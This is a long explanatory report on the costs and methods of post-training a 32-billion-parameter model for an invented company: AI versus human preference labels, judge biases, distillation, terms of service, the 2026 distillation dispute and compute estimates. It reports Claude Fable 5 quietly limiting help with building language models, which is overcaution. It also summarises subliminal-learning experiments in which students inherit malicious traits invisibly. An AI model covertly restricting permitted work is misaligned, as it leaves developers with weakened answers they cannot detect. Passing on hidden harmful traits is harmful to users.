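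Human involvement also did not guarantee quality. A second helpfulness dataset infers preferences from Reddit comment scores, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users upvote jokes and comments that appear early as well as helpful answers, and forum comments are written differently from an assistant's replies.

Judging made up nearly all of the AI cost. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 and judging them cost $1,052.67, or 98.5% of the total. For summarisation, judging was 99.4% of the total. Judging cost this much because each pair received 32 votes, each with a written justification. At the same token prices, two votes per pair, one in each order, would have cost about $66 for the whole helpfulness set. The votes on a helpfulness pair agreed with the majority 92% of the time on average, so most of them probably didn't change the result.

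### How far the result carries

A language model judged the results, and it could favour models that had learned from another language model. To check for this, two team members labelled 50 test comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time and with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, the judge agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but with only 50 comparisons per task, each figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

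In the summarisation test, the judge's instructions make brevity and clean formatting decisive and give no credit for sounding human-written. Models trained on AI feedback wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, against 213 for those trained on human data, so some of the gap on this task may come from the scoring instructions.

Lee and colleagues changed only who did the judging, whereas Banerjee's team compared datasets that differed in prompts, answers and labels. The answers in the AI dataset came from a model that Ai2 had already fine-tuned, and the SFT step trained the new models to imitate them. Part of the apparent benefit of AI judging therefore probably comes from copying a better model.

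The price for human comparisons is taken from a red-teaming project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The team tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. Vendors usually charge more, which strengthens the case for starting with AI feedback. At $5 each, the 10,000 human comparisons that outperformed AI feedback on helpfulness would cost $50,000.

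Two gaps matter more for a developer like the invented company. The trained models and the model that wrote the examples were all small, and a stronger writer or judge might make better results possible. The helpfulness test used only the helpful part of Anthropic's data, so the experiment did not measure how the models respond to harmful requests.

### 100,000 comparisons priced both ways

The table prices the invented company's order with the figures above and those from vendors.

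| Who judges the 100,000 comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open-weight judge, two votes per pair | about $80 |
| Open-weight judge, 32 votes, short conversations | $1,020 |
| Open-weight judge, 32 votes, summaries | $1,940 |
| Commercial judge at one cent per vote, both orders | $2,000 |
| People at $1.30 each, labour only | $130,000 |
| People at $5 each, with waste and staff time | about $800,000 |

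The one-cent price is Lambert's upper limit for a strong commercial model, though very long answers would cost more. Even so, the most expensive AI option costs 0.02% of the company's yearly budget, compared with 8% for the full human purchase.

At these prices, the company's main expense is its own staff. Having one employee spend two weeks writing the judge's instructions and reading samples of its choices costs about $12,800, many times more than running the judge. The time is worthwhile because the judge will apply a badly worded instruction 100,000 times without requesting clarification.

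The low price of AI feedback also makes it easier to keep the data on-policy. The company could collect 100,000 new comparisons after each of five training rounds for about $5,100.

The company may not want all 100,000 comparisons at once. In Banerjee's experiment, $1,000 bought 98,000 helpfulness comparisons, close to the company's order, and Olmo got worse at that level. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers may behave differently. Still, it would be sensible to start with 30,000 or 40,000, measure the results, and put the savings into a better judge or more varied prompts.

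Even so, it may still make sense for the company to buy human data. If human comparisons can eventually make a model more helpful than AI feedback can, the $50,000 needed to surpass AI feedback is half a per cent of the company's budget. The company can afford that, though a university group that runs on a few thousand dollars can't.

### What a judge gets wrong

In the 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. Noise means random errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button, which more labels can average out. If five annotators each err independently on a quarter of comparisons, their majority vote is wrong on about a tenth. Bias means errors in a consistent direction. A judge that favours longer answers will do so in every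 batch, so buying ten times as many labels from it reinforces the same error in the model being trained.

Majority voting has the same limit. Taking 32 votes from one judge removes the randomness in its output and, if the order of the responses is shuffled, the effect of position. Any other bias remains, because all 32 votes share it. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a judge can be consistent and still disagree with people.

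*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three documented biases in AI judges: they tend to favour the answer in first position, longer answers, and answers from models similar to themselves. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since it requires only a second vote with the order swapped. Length bias is harder because a longer answer is sometimes better, but a developer can at least compare how often the judge and people pick the longer answer on the same pairs.

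A model's preference for its own style matters most when the model does several jobs. If a developer uses the same model family to write the answers, judge them and score the finished assistant, the assistant will drift towards that family's habits, and the drift will look like progress in the final test. Using a different family for the final test is a cheap precaution. Banerjee's team did this, and also found that a third judge agreed with the team's evaluator on 84% of helpfulness comparisons and 66% of summaries.

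The rule is too generous to human data, though. Annotators' shared weakness for flattery is also a bias, and averaging their labels doesn't remove it. The Reddit dataset is an extreme case, since its labels came entirely from people and made the models worse. Lambert himself says that human data is reliable only after careful collection and filtering.

### Where a few human labels help most

Two studies found little or no benefit from combining cheap but biased AI feedback with expensive human data. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between the two, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, the mixture failed to beat the better single source for almost every model and task, and sometimes it did worse than both. Llama scored between 52% and 56% on summaries with a mixture, against 59% with human data alone and 72% with AI feedback alone. Lee and colleagues had also found that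 adding AI labels to human feedback brought no gain over human feedback alone.

When only 5% of the budget goes to AI feedback on helpfulness, the model trains on nearly seven AI comparisons for each human one. More importantly, nobody chose which pairs people should judge, so the human labels were just extra examples, many of them on easy pairs that an AI judge would also have got right.

The mixed schemes that report gains use people differently. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and set out to correct their labels, using people to find where the machine labels were wrong. Annotators first checked a small core of pairs under strict rules. They could use search engines and other models but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it against this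 core. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the team looked up as many as eight similar unchecked pairs and had several strong models label them, showing those models human-checked examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs.

The expansion to tens of millions needed no further human work. The team kept a pair without relabelling it if the reward model gave its existing label high confidence, and used judge models on others. It ended up with 26 million pairs and trained eight reward models on them. An 8-billion-parameter one averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model compared, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. These scores measure how well a model ranks answers, and a high score doesn't guarantee a better assistant. Liu and colleagues found that gains on the most popular of these benchmarks often failed to carry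 over to others. Still, the models are free to download, so the invented company could use one to score answers without repeating any of the work.

In a simpler scheme called routing, a program estimates which pairs an AI judge is likely to get wrong, sends those to people, and leaves the rest to the judge. Lambert cites Miranda and colleagues (2025) as evidence that having people label a set of hard pairs and using AI feedback for most of the data gives the best results on broad tests that include reasoning. If the invented company sent 5% of its pairs to annotators at $5 each, it would pay $25,000 for those and under $1,000 for AI feedback on the other 95,000.

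A developer can also choose which answers to pair. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow from chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. If one answer has a probability p of beating another, they treat the value of comparing the two as proportional to p(1−p), which is highest at 50% and near zero when the result is obvious. In simulations with 100 items, their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. But they didn't train a language model, and their method needs several rounds, each using the results of the last, so it would be slow with a vendor that delivers weekly.

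These results are consistent with Banerjee's. AI feedback is a cheaper substitute for human labels added in bulk, but more of it cannot replace human labels aimed at the AI judge's mistakes. However, the studies measured different things, and none compared routing with using only human or only AI labels at equal cost. Banerjee and colleagues name small amounts of targeted human data as a question for future work.

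### Correcting a biased judge

Xia and colleagues offer a more formal method, which uses a small human sample to measure the bias in AI labels and subtract it. They warn that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled set does not generally remove the bias, because the AI labels still dominate the training.

For example, suppose the AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. The developer also has human labels for 5,000 of these pairs, and on those the judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 15 points, and subtracting that from its 70% on the full set gives 55% as the best estimate of people's preference. The developer estimates the error from the small sample but still gets most of the data from the large set.

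Xia's team applies the same subtraction to the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small:

corrected loss = loss on all AI-labelled pairs − average over the human-labelled pairs of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

If the judge and people agree on every pair in the sample, the second term is zero and the method is ordinary DPO. Where they disagree, the second term cancels the judge's influence on the kinds of answers it misjudges. The developer doesn't have to know in advance whether the judge is misled by length, style or something else. In tests on sentiment, summaries and short dialogues, the method did nearly as well as training on human labels alone.

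If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method must also weight each answer by how likely the developer's own model would be to write it. These weights can become extreme for long texts. The developer can avoid them by having people label a random sample of the pairs the AI judge labelled. With 5,000 human labels at $5 each, it would spend about $26,000 in all, a thirtieth of the price of buying every label from people.

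Random sampling conflicts with routing, though, because someone who checks only the hard pairs will conclude that the judge is much worse than it is. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) deals with a related problem, in which expensive true labels and cheaper preferences share one budget. Its method favours informative items but records each item's chance of selection, so that the analysis can allow for it. The paper proves that some true labels are essential, because without them the estimate settles on the wrong value however much data there is. It tests the method on statistical estimates, such as how hedged wording relates to politeness, and not on training a model. A small team would find it easier to keep a random sample for measuring the judge and a separate set of hard cases for training.

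### Safety behaviour and whose values a judge reproduces

The direct evidence on harmlessness predates Banerjee's experiment and favours AI feedback. In Lee's study, people rated 88% of answers harmless when the model was trained with AI feedback, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for supervised fine-tuning alone. In Bai's study, crowdworkers found models trained on AI labels less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels.

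Both results have caveats. Lee's team measured the share of answers that were harmless, so an assistant that refused everything would score 100%. Bai's team had found that its earlier human-trained assistant became evasive because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, so in the new tests the team told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the advantage therefore came from a change in what the developer asked for. A developer could have given human annotators the new instruction too, but would have had to pay for the labels again.

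Both teams also worked at large companies with judge models that were strong for their time. Bai and colleagues found that models got much better at recognising harm as they became more capable, so a cheap judge that is good enough for tone and clarity may miss a subtle harm. Judging costs so little that a small developer has no good reason to save money on the judge for safety data. It should also test the resulting model for needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

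A judge also has to reproduce somebody's values. Banerjee instructs it to give the ranking that the majority of humans would give, which is a reasonable default but deliberately leaves out minority preferences. A constitution makes the choice of values visible, because ten principles are much easier to read than 100,000 labels, but it doesn't make the choice fair. Bai's team chose its principles fairly informally for research, and wrote that a wider group of people should revise them.

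In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine how well a model can predict different people's choices from their profiles. Its accuracy varies from person to person, so training on its predictions serves some people worse than others. They also prove that collecting human labels where they most improve the average can leave one group badly served, even if the budget could have met everyone's needs. Their method gives extra weight to people whose choices the model predicts poorly and to any group the developer names.

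When 20% of the comparisons, chosen this way, had true labels, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between using AI labels alone and using true labels alone. These training tests used synthetic personas, so the results show that targeting can work but are weak evidence of how well it would serve any real community. For the invented company, the same share would be 20,000 human comparisons, which would cost $100,000 at $5 each. Buying them would make most sense if the company's users differ from the people whose preferences shaped the judge, for example in language, religion or profession. The company would also have to recruit annotators from among those users.

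## Training on the outputs of a stronger model

An open-weight judge could label the invented company's 100,000 comparisons for about $80, which covers running the judge but not building it. Many methods are cheap because another organisation has already spent millions of dollars on a strong model, and the smaller developer pays only for the tokens it gets from that model. A judge provides only its choices between answers. A developer can get much more from a stronger model, the teacher, by training its own model, the student, to reproduce what the teacher writes or to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each token. Both are forms of distillation.

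### Copying the teacher's answers

In the simpler procedure, the developer discards the teacher's bad answers and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning. This requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a model available only through a paid interface (an API).

The weakness is that the student is trained only on text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own earlier tokens. Once it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it is in a situation none of its training examples covered, and it is more likely to go wrong again. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert borrows an estimate from research on imitation learning. If the student has a small, fixed chance of departing from the teacher at each step, the accumulated error can grow with the square of the answer's length, so an answer twice as long could contain four times the error. He treats this as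 an analogy, because the original proof concerns single right or wrong actions and language models predict probabilities.

### Scoring the student's own answers

On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher scores each token of it. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

L(θ) = E [ Σₜ D( π_θ(· | sₜ) ‖ π_T(· | sₜ) ) ]

Here π_θ is the student, with parameters θ that training adjusts, and π_T is the teacher, which stays fixed. The symbol sₜ is the prompt plus everything the student has written before token t. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. The sum runs over the tokens of one answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers that the student itself writes.

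Developers usually score only the token the student wrote, taking the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. Suppose a student, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Sydney", which it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher gave 5%. The score is about −2.3, and training makes "Sydney" less likely at that point. A token to which the teacher gives 80% and the student 40% scores about +0.7. This method shows which word went wrong, whereas a reward model gives one score for a whole answer. By the same estimate from imitation research, error grows only in proportion to the answer's length, because the student gets corrections in the positions its own mistakes lead to.

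The method needs the teacher's probabilities for tokens that another model chose. Commercial APIs don't expose the necessary information, according to Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, so the developer has to run the teacher itself. The two models usually also need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the student writes "Canberra" as three tokens and the teacher treats it as one, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, mentions workarounds, such as mapping one model's tokens to the other's, but leaves open how practical they are.

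The teacher therefore usually has to come from the student's own model family. Lambert thinks this partly explains why the method works so well at large developers, which train whole families of models. Alibaba used a form of it for Qwen3. Xiaomi and DeepSeek used several specialist teachers, such as one for mathematics and one for code, to train a single final model. A small company can plan for this by choosing a base model from a family that includes a larger open-weight model.

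Distillation can also work without a stronger teacher. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by self-distillation. A judge checked the model's attempts for common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found one. The model with the hint then served as teacher for the same model without it. Nothing in the procedure limits the hints to bugs, so a developer could presumably use reminders about good behaviour in the same way.

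### What a teacher costs and what it shows

The strongest closed models are expensive to use as teachers. Willison (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the invented company instead runs an open-weight teacher on eight chips rented at $2 an hour each, and together they generate 5,000 tokens a second, it gets 18 million tokens an hour at about $0.89 per million. The real speed depends heavily on the model and on how many requests it handles at once. The table applies both prices to the approximate sizes that Lambert lists for three well-known public datasets, counting every token as the teacher's output.

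| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Closed teacher | Open-weight teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | $400 | $9 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | $20,000 | $440 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | $400,000 | $8,900 |

Even $20,000 is only 0.2% of the company's yearly budget, so price alone would not rule out a closed teacher for an ordinary assistant. Price is a bigger concern for reasoning models, because their answers include long working and so use more tokens.

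In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that training data without reasoning traces would be very hard to use. Closed models no longer show these traces. Google's Gemini once did, and Lambert thinks Google hid them probably for fear of distillation. A developer that runs an open-weight model can see all of its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes training copies of one student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some copies were trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and others on what a customer sees: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use. After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces generally did better. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after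 further reinforcement learning, they stayed ahead only when they could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI takes this as a reason to guard the traces. A small developer whose users won't pay for long reasoning could equally conclude that summaries are nearly as good.

The strongest model is often not the best teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts have struggled to update their recipes to the strongest teachers, and often a smaller, unexpected model works best. Researchers have repeatedly seen a good teacher's answers make a student worse, for reasons they couldn't predict. Trying several teachers on a few thousand prompts each costs very little at these prices, so it is worth doing before paying for a large set of answers.

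### What the terms of service allow

All the leading American companies restrict the use of their models' outputs for training. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers gives them ownership of the output but forbids them to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". It makes exceptions for models that mainly classify or organise data, if the customer keeps them to itself, and for fine-tuning through OpenAI's own services. A newer version took effect in January 2026, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes the ban and its exceptions as still in place. The consumer terms forbid users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to extract output automatically.

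Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as stating that "using Claude to develop competing models already violates our Terms of Service". Google's terms for Gemini also bar customers from using it to develop competing models.

The hypothetical company could probably train an internal safety classifier on OpenAI's outputs. A general assistant sold to the public would very likely count as a competitor, though the 2025 agreement doesn't define the term. The agreement normally protects both sides from claims for lost profits, but that protection doesn't cover a customer that breaks these restrictions. For a firm with $10 million a year, such a claim would be a much bigger risk than the $20,000 bill for data.

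Enforcement against small developers has been rare. In *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, May 2026), Lambert wrote that he knew of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent Chinese ones. He added that most start-ups and research groups had very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his AI company, xAI, had distilled from OpenAI.

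What counts as distillation is also unclear. Ai2's olmOCR and similar models turn PDF files into clean text. A team might use GPT to write the first training examples for such a model, use the model to convert millions of documents, and then train a new language model on the converted text. Nobody has settled whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

Using open-weight models as teachers avoids most of this, if their licences permit training on their outputs. Nvidia trained its recent Nemotron models largely on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. The investor Sequoia Capital reports in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. Sequoia argues that American developers can legally learn from a Chinese model but not from GPT or Claude. If the accusations against the Chinese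 companies are true, some of what American developers learn from their models comes indirectly from GPT and Claude.

### The 2026 dispute over distillation

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic then accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

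Lambert first addressed scale, calling DeepSeek's share negligible. If each exchange of the other two was 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, they would have gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. He granted that this much data could improve a model meaningfully but doubted that it was crucial, because the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that the effect has been oversold, though he considers teacher data a very good start for reasoning.

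In "The distillation panic", Lambert objected to the phrase "distillation attacks" because distillation itself is a standard technique. He wants people to call fake identities and tricks that extract hidden reasoning jailbreaking or abuse. By then, a bill had left a congressional committee, and Congress was also looking into American companies that build on Chinese models. Lambert fears that vague rules would make these models too risky to use, which would hurt Western academics and smaller companies because replacing them would take more than six months.

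The later accusations are much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claims against seven companies. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The DeepSeek figure is about 80 times the one Lambert had dismissed. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

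Lambert's estimate of the volume is therefore out of date, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a company's model improved, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure. The American companies have a commercial interest in the matter and haven't published the records behind their counts. Moonshot denies that it developed its models through distillation.

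Lambert thinks distillation now matters less because the largest developers get more of their performance from reinforcement learning. Smaller developers that can't afford much reinforcement learning still get most of their improvement from supervised fine-tuning, where a stronger model's outputs help most, so they have more to lose from a ban on distillation than the companies that provoked one.

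Restrictions have already begun to affect this method. Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudulent users exploited most. It lists huge volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus among the signs of a distillation campaign, and an honest team that generates 100,000 answers from a template would show all of them. Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning. By October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company claimed to have cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%, with fewer than 0.1% false alarms. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

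When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the limits visible within days, and flagged requests now fall back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026). An open refusal is much better for developers collecting training data, because secretly weakened answers could go straight into the training set.

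### What the student inherits

A student model copies its teacher's habits along with its knowledge. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's text, since a model that learns to predict text picks up words that often occur together. A false name is easy to find and remove, but pet phrases and recurring factual errors are harder to notice, especially if the developer tests the student with a judge model from the teacher's family.

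Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* that distillation can also make models more alike and less able to handle complex or unfamiliar tasks. Lambert is less worried. He thinks models trained on model output become progressively narrower mainly when they are trained repeatedly on one model's unfiltered text. Developers can avoid this by using several teachers, adding some human data, and removing duplicates and poor answers. A small team that relies on one teacher and has no time to filter runs a greater risk of this narrowing than Ai2 does.

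A student model can inherit traits from its teacher that don't show in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except plain numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on 10,000 of these lists. This student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The team repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become generally malicious after training on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about a tenth of a set of harmless questions.

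The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. The team also proved that, for a single small training step, a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher whatever the data are about. Most small developers are fairly safe from this because they train on answers from someone else's unrelated model. A larger model in the same family normally has different starting weights too, even if it shares the tokenizer. The danger is greatest for a developer that builds its own specialist teachers from one base model and distils them back into it. That developer has to test each teacher before using it, because reading the data wouldn't reveal a bad trait.

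### Whether good behaviour transfers as well as skill

Anthropic and OpenAI both claim that distilled models gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. Both have an incentive to say so, but the mechanism is plausible. A student model learns from the examples it gets, and if those are all about programming, it may learn much that is useful for cyberattacks without any examples of the teacher refusing to help with one. Some safeguards are separate classifiers that block a request before the teacher answers, so a student can't learn them from the teacher's text. OpenAI's experiment measured cyber skill, so it doesn't show how often a student refuses.

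Refusals should transfer by the same mechanism if the developer asks for them, because supervised fine-tuning can teach a teacher's polite refusal like any other text. Bai's team did much the same in the first stage of Constitutional AI, when it fine-tuned a model on revised answers to harmful requests. On-policy distillation could go further, because the teacher would score the student's own output as it began to write a harmful answer.

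Training on a stronger model's outputs transfers skill more reliably than good behaviour. A developer can run a program or check a sum and discard the wrong answers, but it has no such test for whether a refusal was wise. The stronger model's standards may also differ from the developer's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer users away from censored topics. If that is right, DeepSeek used Claude's outputs to teach behaviour that Anthropic would be unlikely to consider good.

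The remedy is cheap for the invented company. Suppose it adds 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless but dangerous-sounding, and an open-weight teacher writes a 500-token answer to each. At $0.89 per million tokens, the answers cost less than $5. Paying an employee to spend a week checking a sample costs about $6,400.

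## Compute for preference training and reinforcement learning

The hypothetical company can get its 100,000 comparisons for between about $80 and $800,000, and then has to rent chips to train on them. The number of chips it needs at once depends on what the training method keeps in memory, and the rental time depends on how much text the model has to process and generate.

### What each method keeps in memory

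A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB of memory when it is only being run, at 2 bytes per parameter. Training it takes 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, because the program also stores a more precise copy of each weight, the gradient (which way to adjust the weight) and two running averages that smooth the adjustments. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two figures.

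Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of early RLHF, needs at least four models, according to *Efficient RLHF* (2023). The first is the model in training, and the second is a reward model that scores its answers. The third is a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The developer penalises the model in training for moving far from this copy, because otherwise that model can drift into odd text that scores well. The fourth is the critic, which predicts the final score from a partly written answer. If the critic predicted 4 and the answer scored 6, training makes that answer more likely. The critic has to keep learning as the model in training changes, so a critic of the same size takes another 512 GB.

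Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score replaces the critic's prediction. If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5, and training favours the last two over the first two. DPO needs only the model in training and the reference model.

LoRA can be combined with any of these methods. It freezes the original weights, which take 2 bytes each, and trains only a small set of added weights, which take 16 bytes each. If the company added 200 million weights, they would take 3.2 GB. Switching off the added weights restores the starting model, so the developer doesn't need a second copy as a reference.

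| Method, 32B model | Trained | Frozen | Memory | 80 GB chips, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Model, critic | Reference, reward model | 1,152 GB | 15 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Model | Reference, reward model | 640 GB | 8 |
| DPO | Model | Reference | 576 GB | 8 |
| DPO with LoRA | Added weights | Model | little over 64 GB | 1 |

These are minimums, because the chips also need room for intermediate results. While it writes, a model stores values for every earlier token of every answer in progress. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a developer can cut this memory by writing fewer answers at a time, but the run then takes longer. GRPO fills eight chips completely, so the company would need more. Chips like these usually come in servers of eight, so GRPO or PPO would need two servers and DPO one. With LoRA, DPO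 would just about fit on a single chip, though two would leave some spare memory, and reinforcement learning would add 64 GB for the reward model.

Developers can reduce hardware requirements by replacing the reward model with a program when answers can be checked automatically. Some leave out the reference model, which brings GRPO down to 512 GB of memory. *Efficient RLHF* used LoRA for PPO and skipped full training "due to its extreme cost". *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), a small project with one 48 GB chip, couldn't fit full training in memory, so it used LoRA and limited groups to eight answers.

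### Counting the operations

A model does about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about 6 for each token it trains on. Suppose each answer in the company's comparisons is 1,000 tokens long, including the prompt. The 100,000 pairs then contain 200 million tokens. In DPO, the main model trains on all of them and the reference model reads them once:

(6 + 2) × 32 billion parameters × 200 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹ operations

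An H100, the chip used for Olmo 3, can do at most about 989 trillion of these operations a second. Training runs never reach that maximum for their whole length. Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% of it when they trained the 32-billion-parameter base model. At 40%, one pass of DPO takes about 36 GPU-hours, which costs $72 at $2 per GPU-hour, the middle of the range of $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assume.

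In a GRPO run, if the model writes 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts, again at 1,000 tokens each, it produces 1.6 billion tokens. Each token requires 2 operations per parameter to write, 2 to score, 2 for the reference model and 6 to train on. That is 12 operations per parameter instead of 8, on eight times as many tokens, so the run takes about 430 GPU-hours, or $860.

PPO's critic adds 2 operations per parameter for prediction and 6 for training. These two steps bring a PPO round to the six that *ReaL* (2024) describes, and the total to about 720 GPU-hours for the same number of answers. But PPO doesn't need a group to average over, so a developer can use fewer answers per prompt.

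Reasoning affects cost much more than the choice between these algorithms does. If the model writes 20,000 tokens per answer, the GRPO run takes twenty times as long, about 8,600 GPU-hours, or $17,000. This estimate is a little low because each new token takes more compute when it follows a long text.

LoRA saves far less computation than memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, a Hugging Face guide for developers, estimates that it takes about 67% of the compute of full training, because it doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. In GRPO, this saving applies only to the training step. Writing answers, scoring them and comparing them with the reference model take as much compute as before, so the company's 430 GPU-hours would fall only to about 360.

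### Why real runs take much longer

The 40% assumption is reasonable for training on existing text, because a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. But when the model writes its own answers, it needs each token before it can produce the next, so for every token the chips have to read all 64 GB of weights from memory and then do very little arithmetic with them. Writing many answers in parallel lets the chips use each read for many tokens, though memory limits how many answers they can write at once.

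Li and colleagues published timings that show this effect for a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100 chips. Writing the answers for one PPO step took 181 seconds and updating the model on them took 160, although the update needs three times as many operations. The chips therefore ran at roughly 7% of their maximum speed while writing and 23% while updating.

Answers also differ in length, and training has to wait for the longest. In the second reinforcement-learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time. Generating answers made up 87% of each step. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used separate chips for generation and training. The training chips were still idle about three-quarters of the time, even though the team let answers of different lengths overlap and updated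 the generating model mid-run.

Olmo 3's token counts provide a check on the company's estimate. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model used about 564 million training tokens and 5,706 GPU-hours. At 12 operations per parameter per token, that is about 1% of the chips' capacity. The Think model used 18.7 billion tokens and 95,900 GPU-hours, or about 2% of capacity. The real rates were somewhat higher if the team generated answers that it never trained on, but they were certainly far below 40%. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Olmo 3's rates are at the bottom of the lower range.

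The next table applies Olmo 3's measured pace to the company's runs. Morrison and colleagues give no token count for DPO, so the DPO row uses their whole Instruct run.

| Run, 32B model | At 40% | Cost | At Olmo 3's pace | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100,000 pairs | 36 GPU-hours | $72 | 775 GPU-hours | $1,550 |
| GRPO, 1,000 tokens per answer | 430 | $860 | 16,000 | $32,000 |
| GRPO, 20,000 tokens per answer | 8,600 | $17,000 | 164,000 | $330,000 |

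Smaller set-ups can run their chips much closer to maximum speed than Olmo 3 did. In one variant, Li and colleagues froze the critic and used its predictions as the reward, which takes the same 12 operations per token as the company's GRPO run. Their eight chips averaged about 17% of their maximum speed over a whole step. At that rate, the company's short-answer run would take about 1,000 GPU-hours and cost $2,000. A 32-billion-parameter model spread over two servers would probably run less efficiently than this but more efficiently than Olmo 3, which leaves a wide range of $2,000 to $32,000. The company can only narrow that range by timing a few steps on its own chips before it commits to a run.

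### What developers report spending

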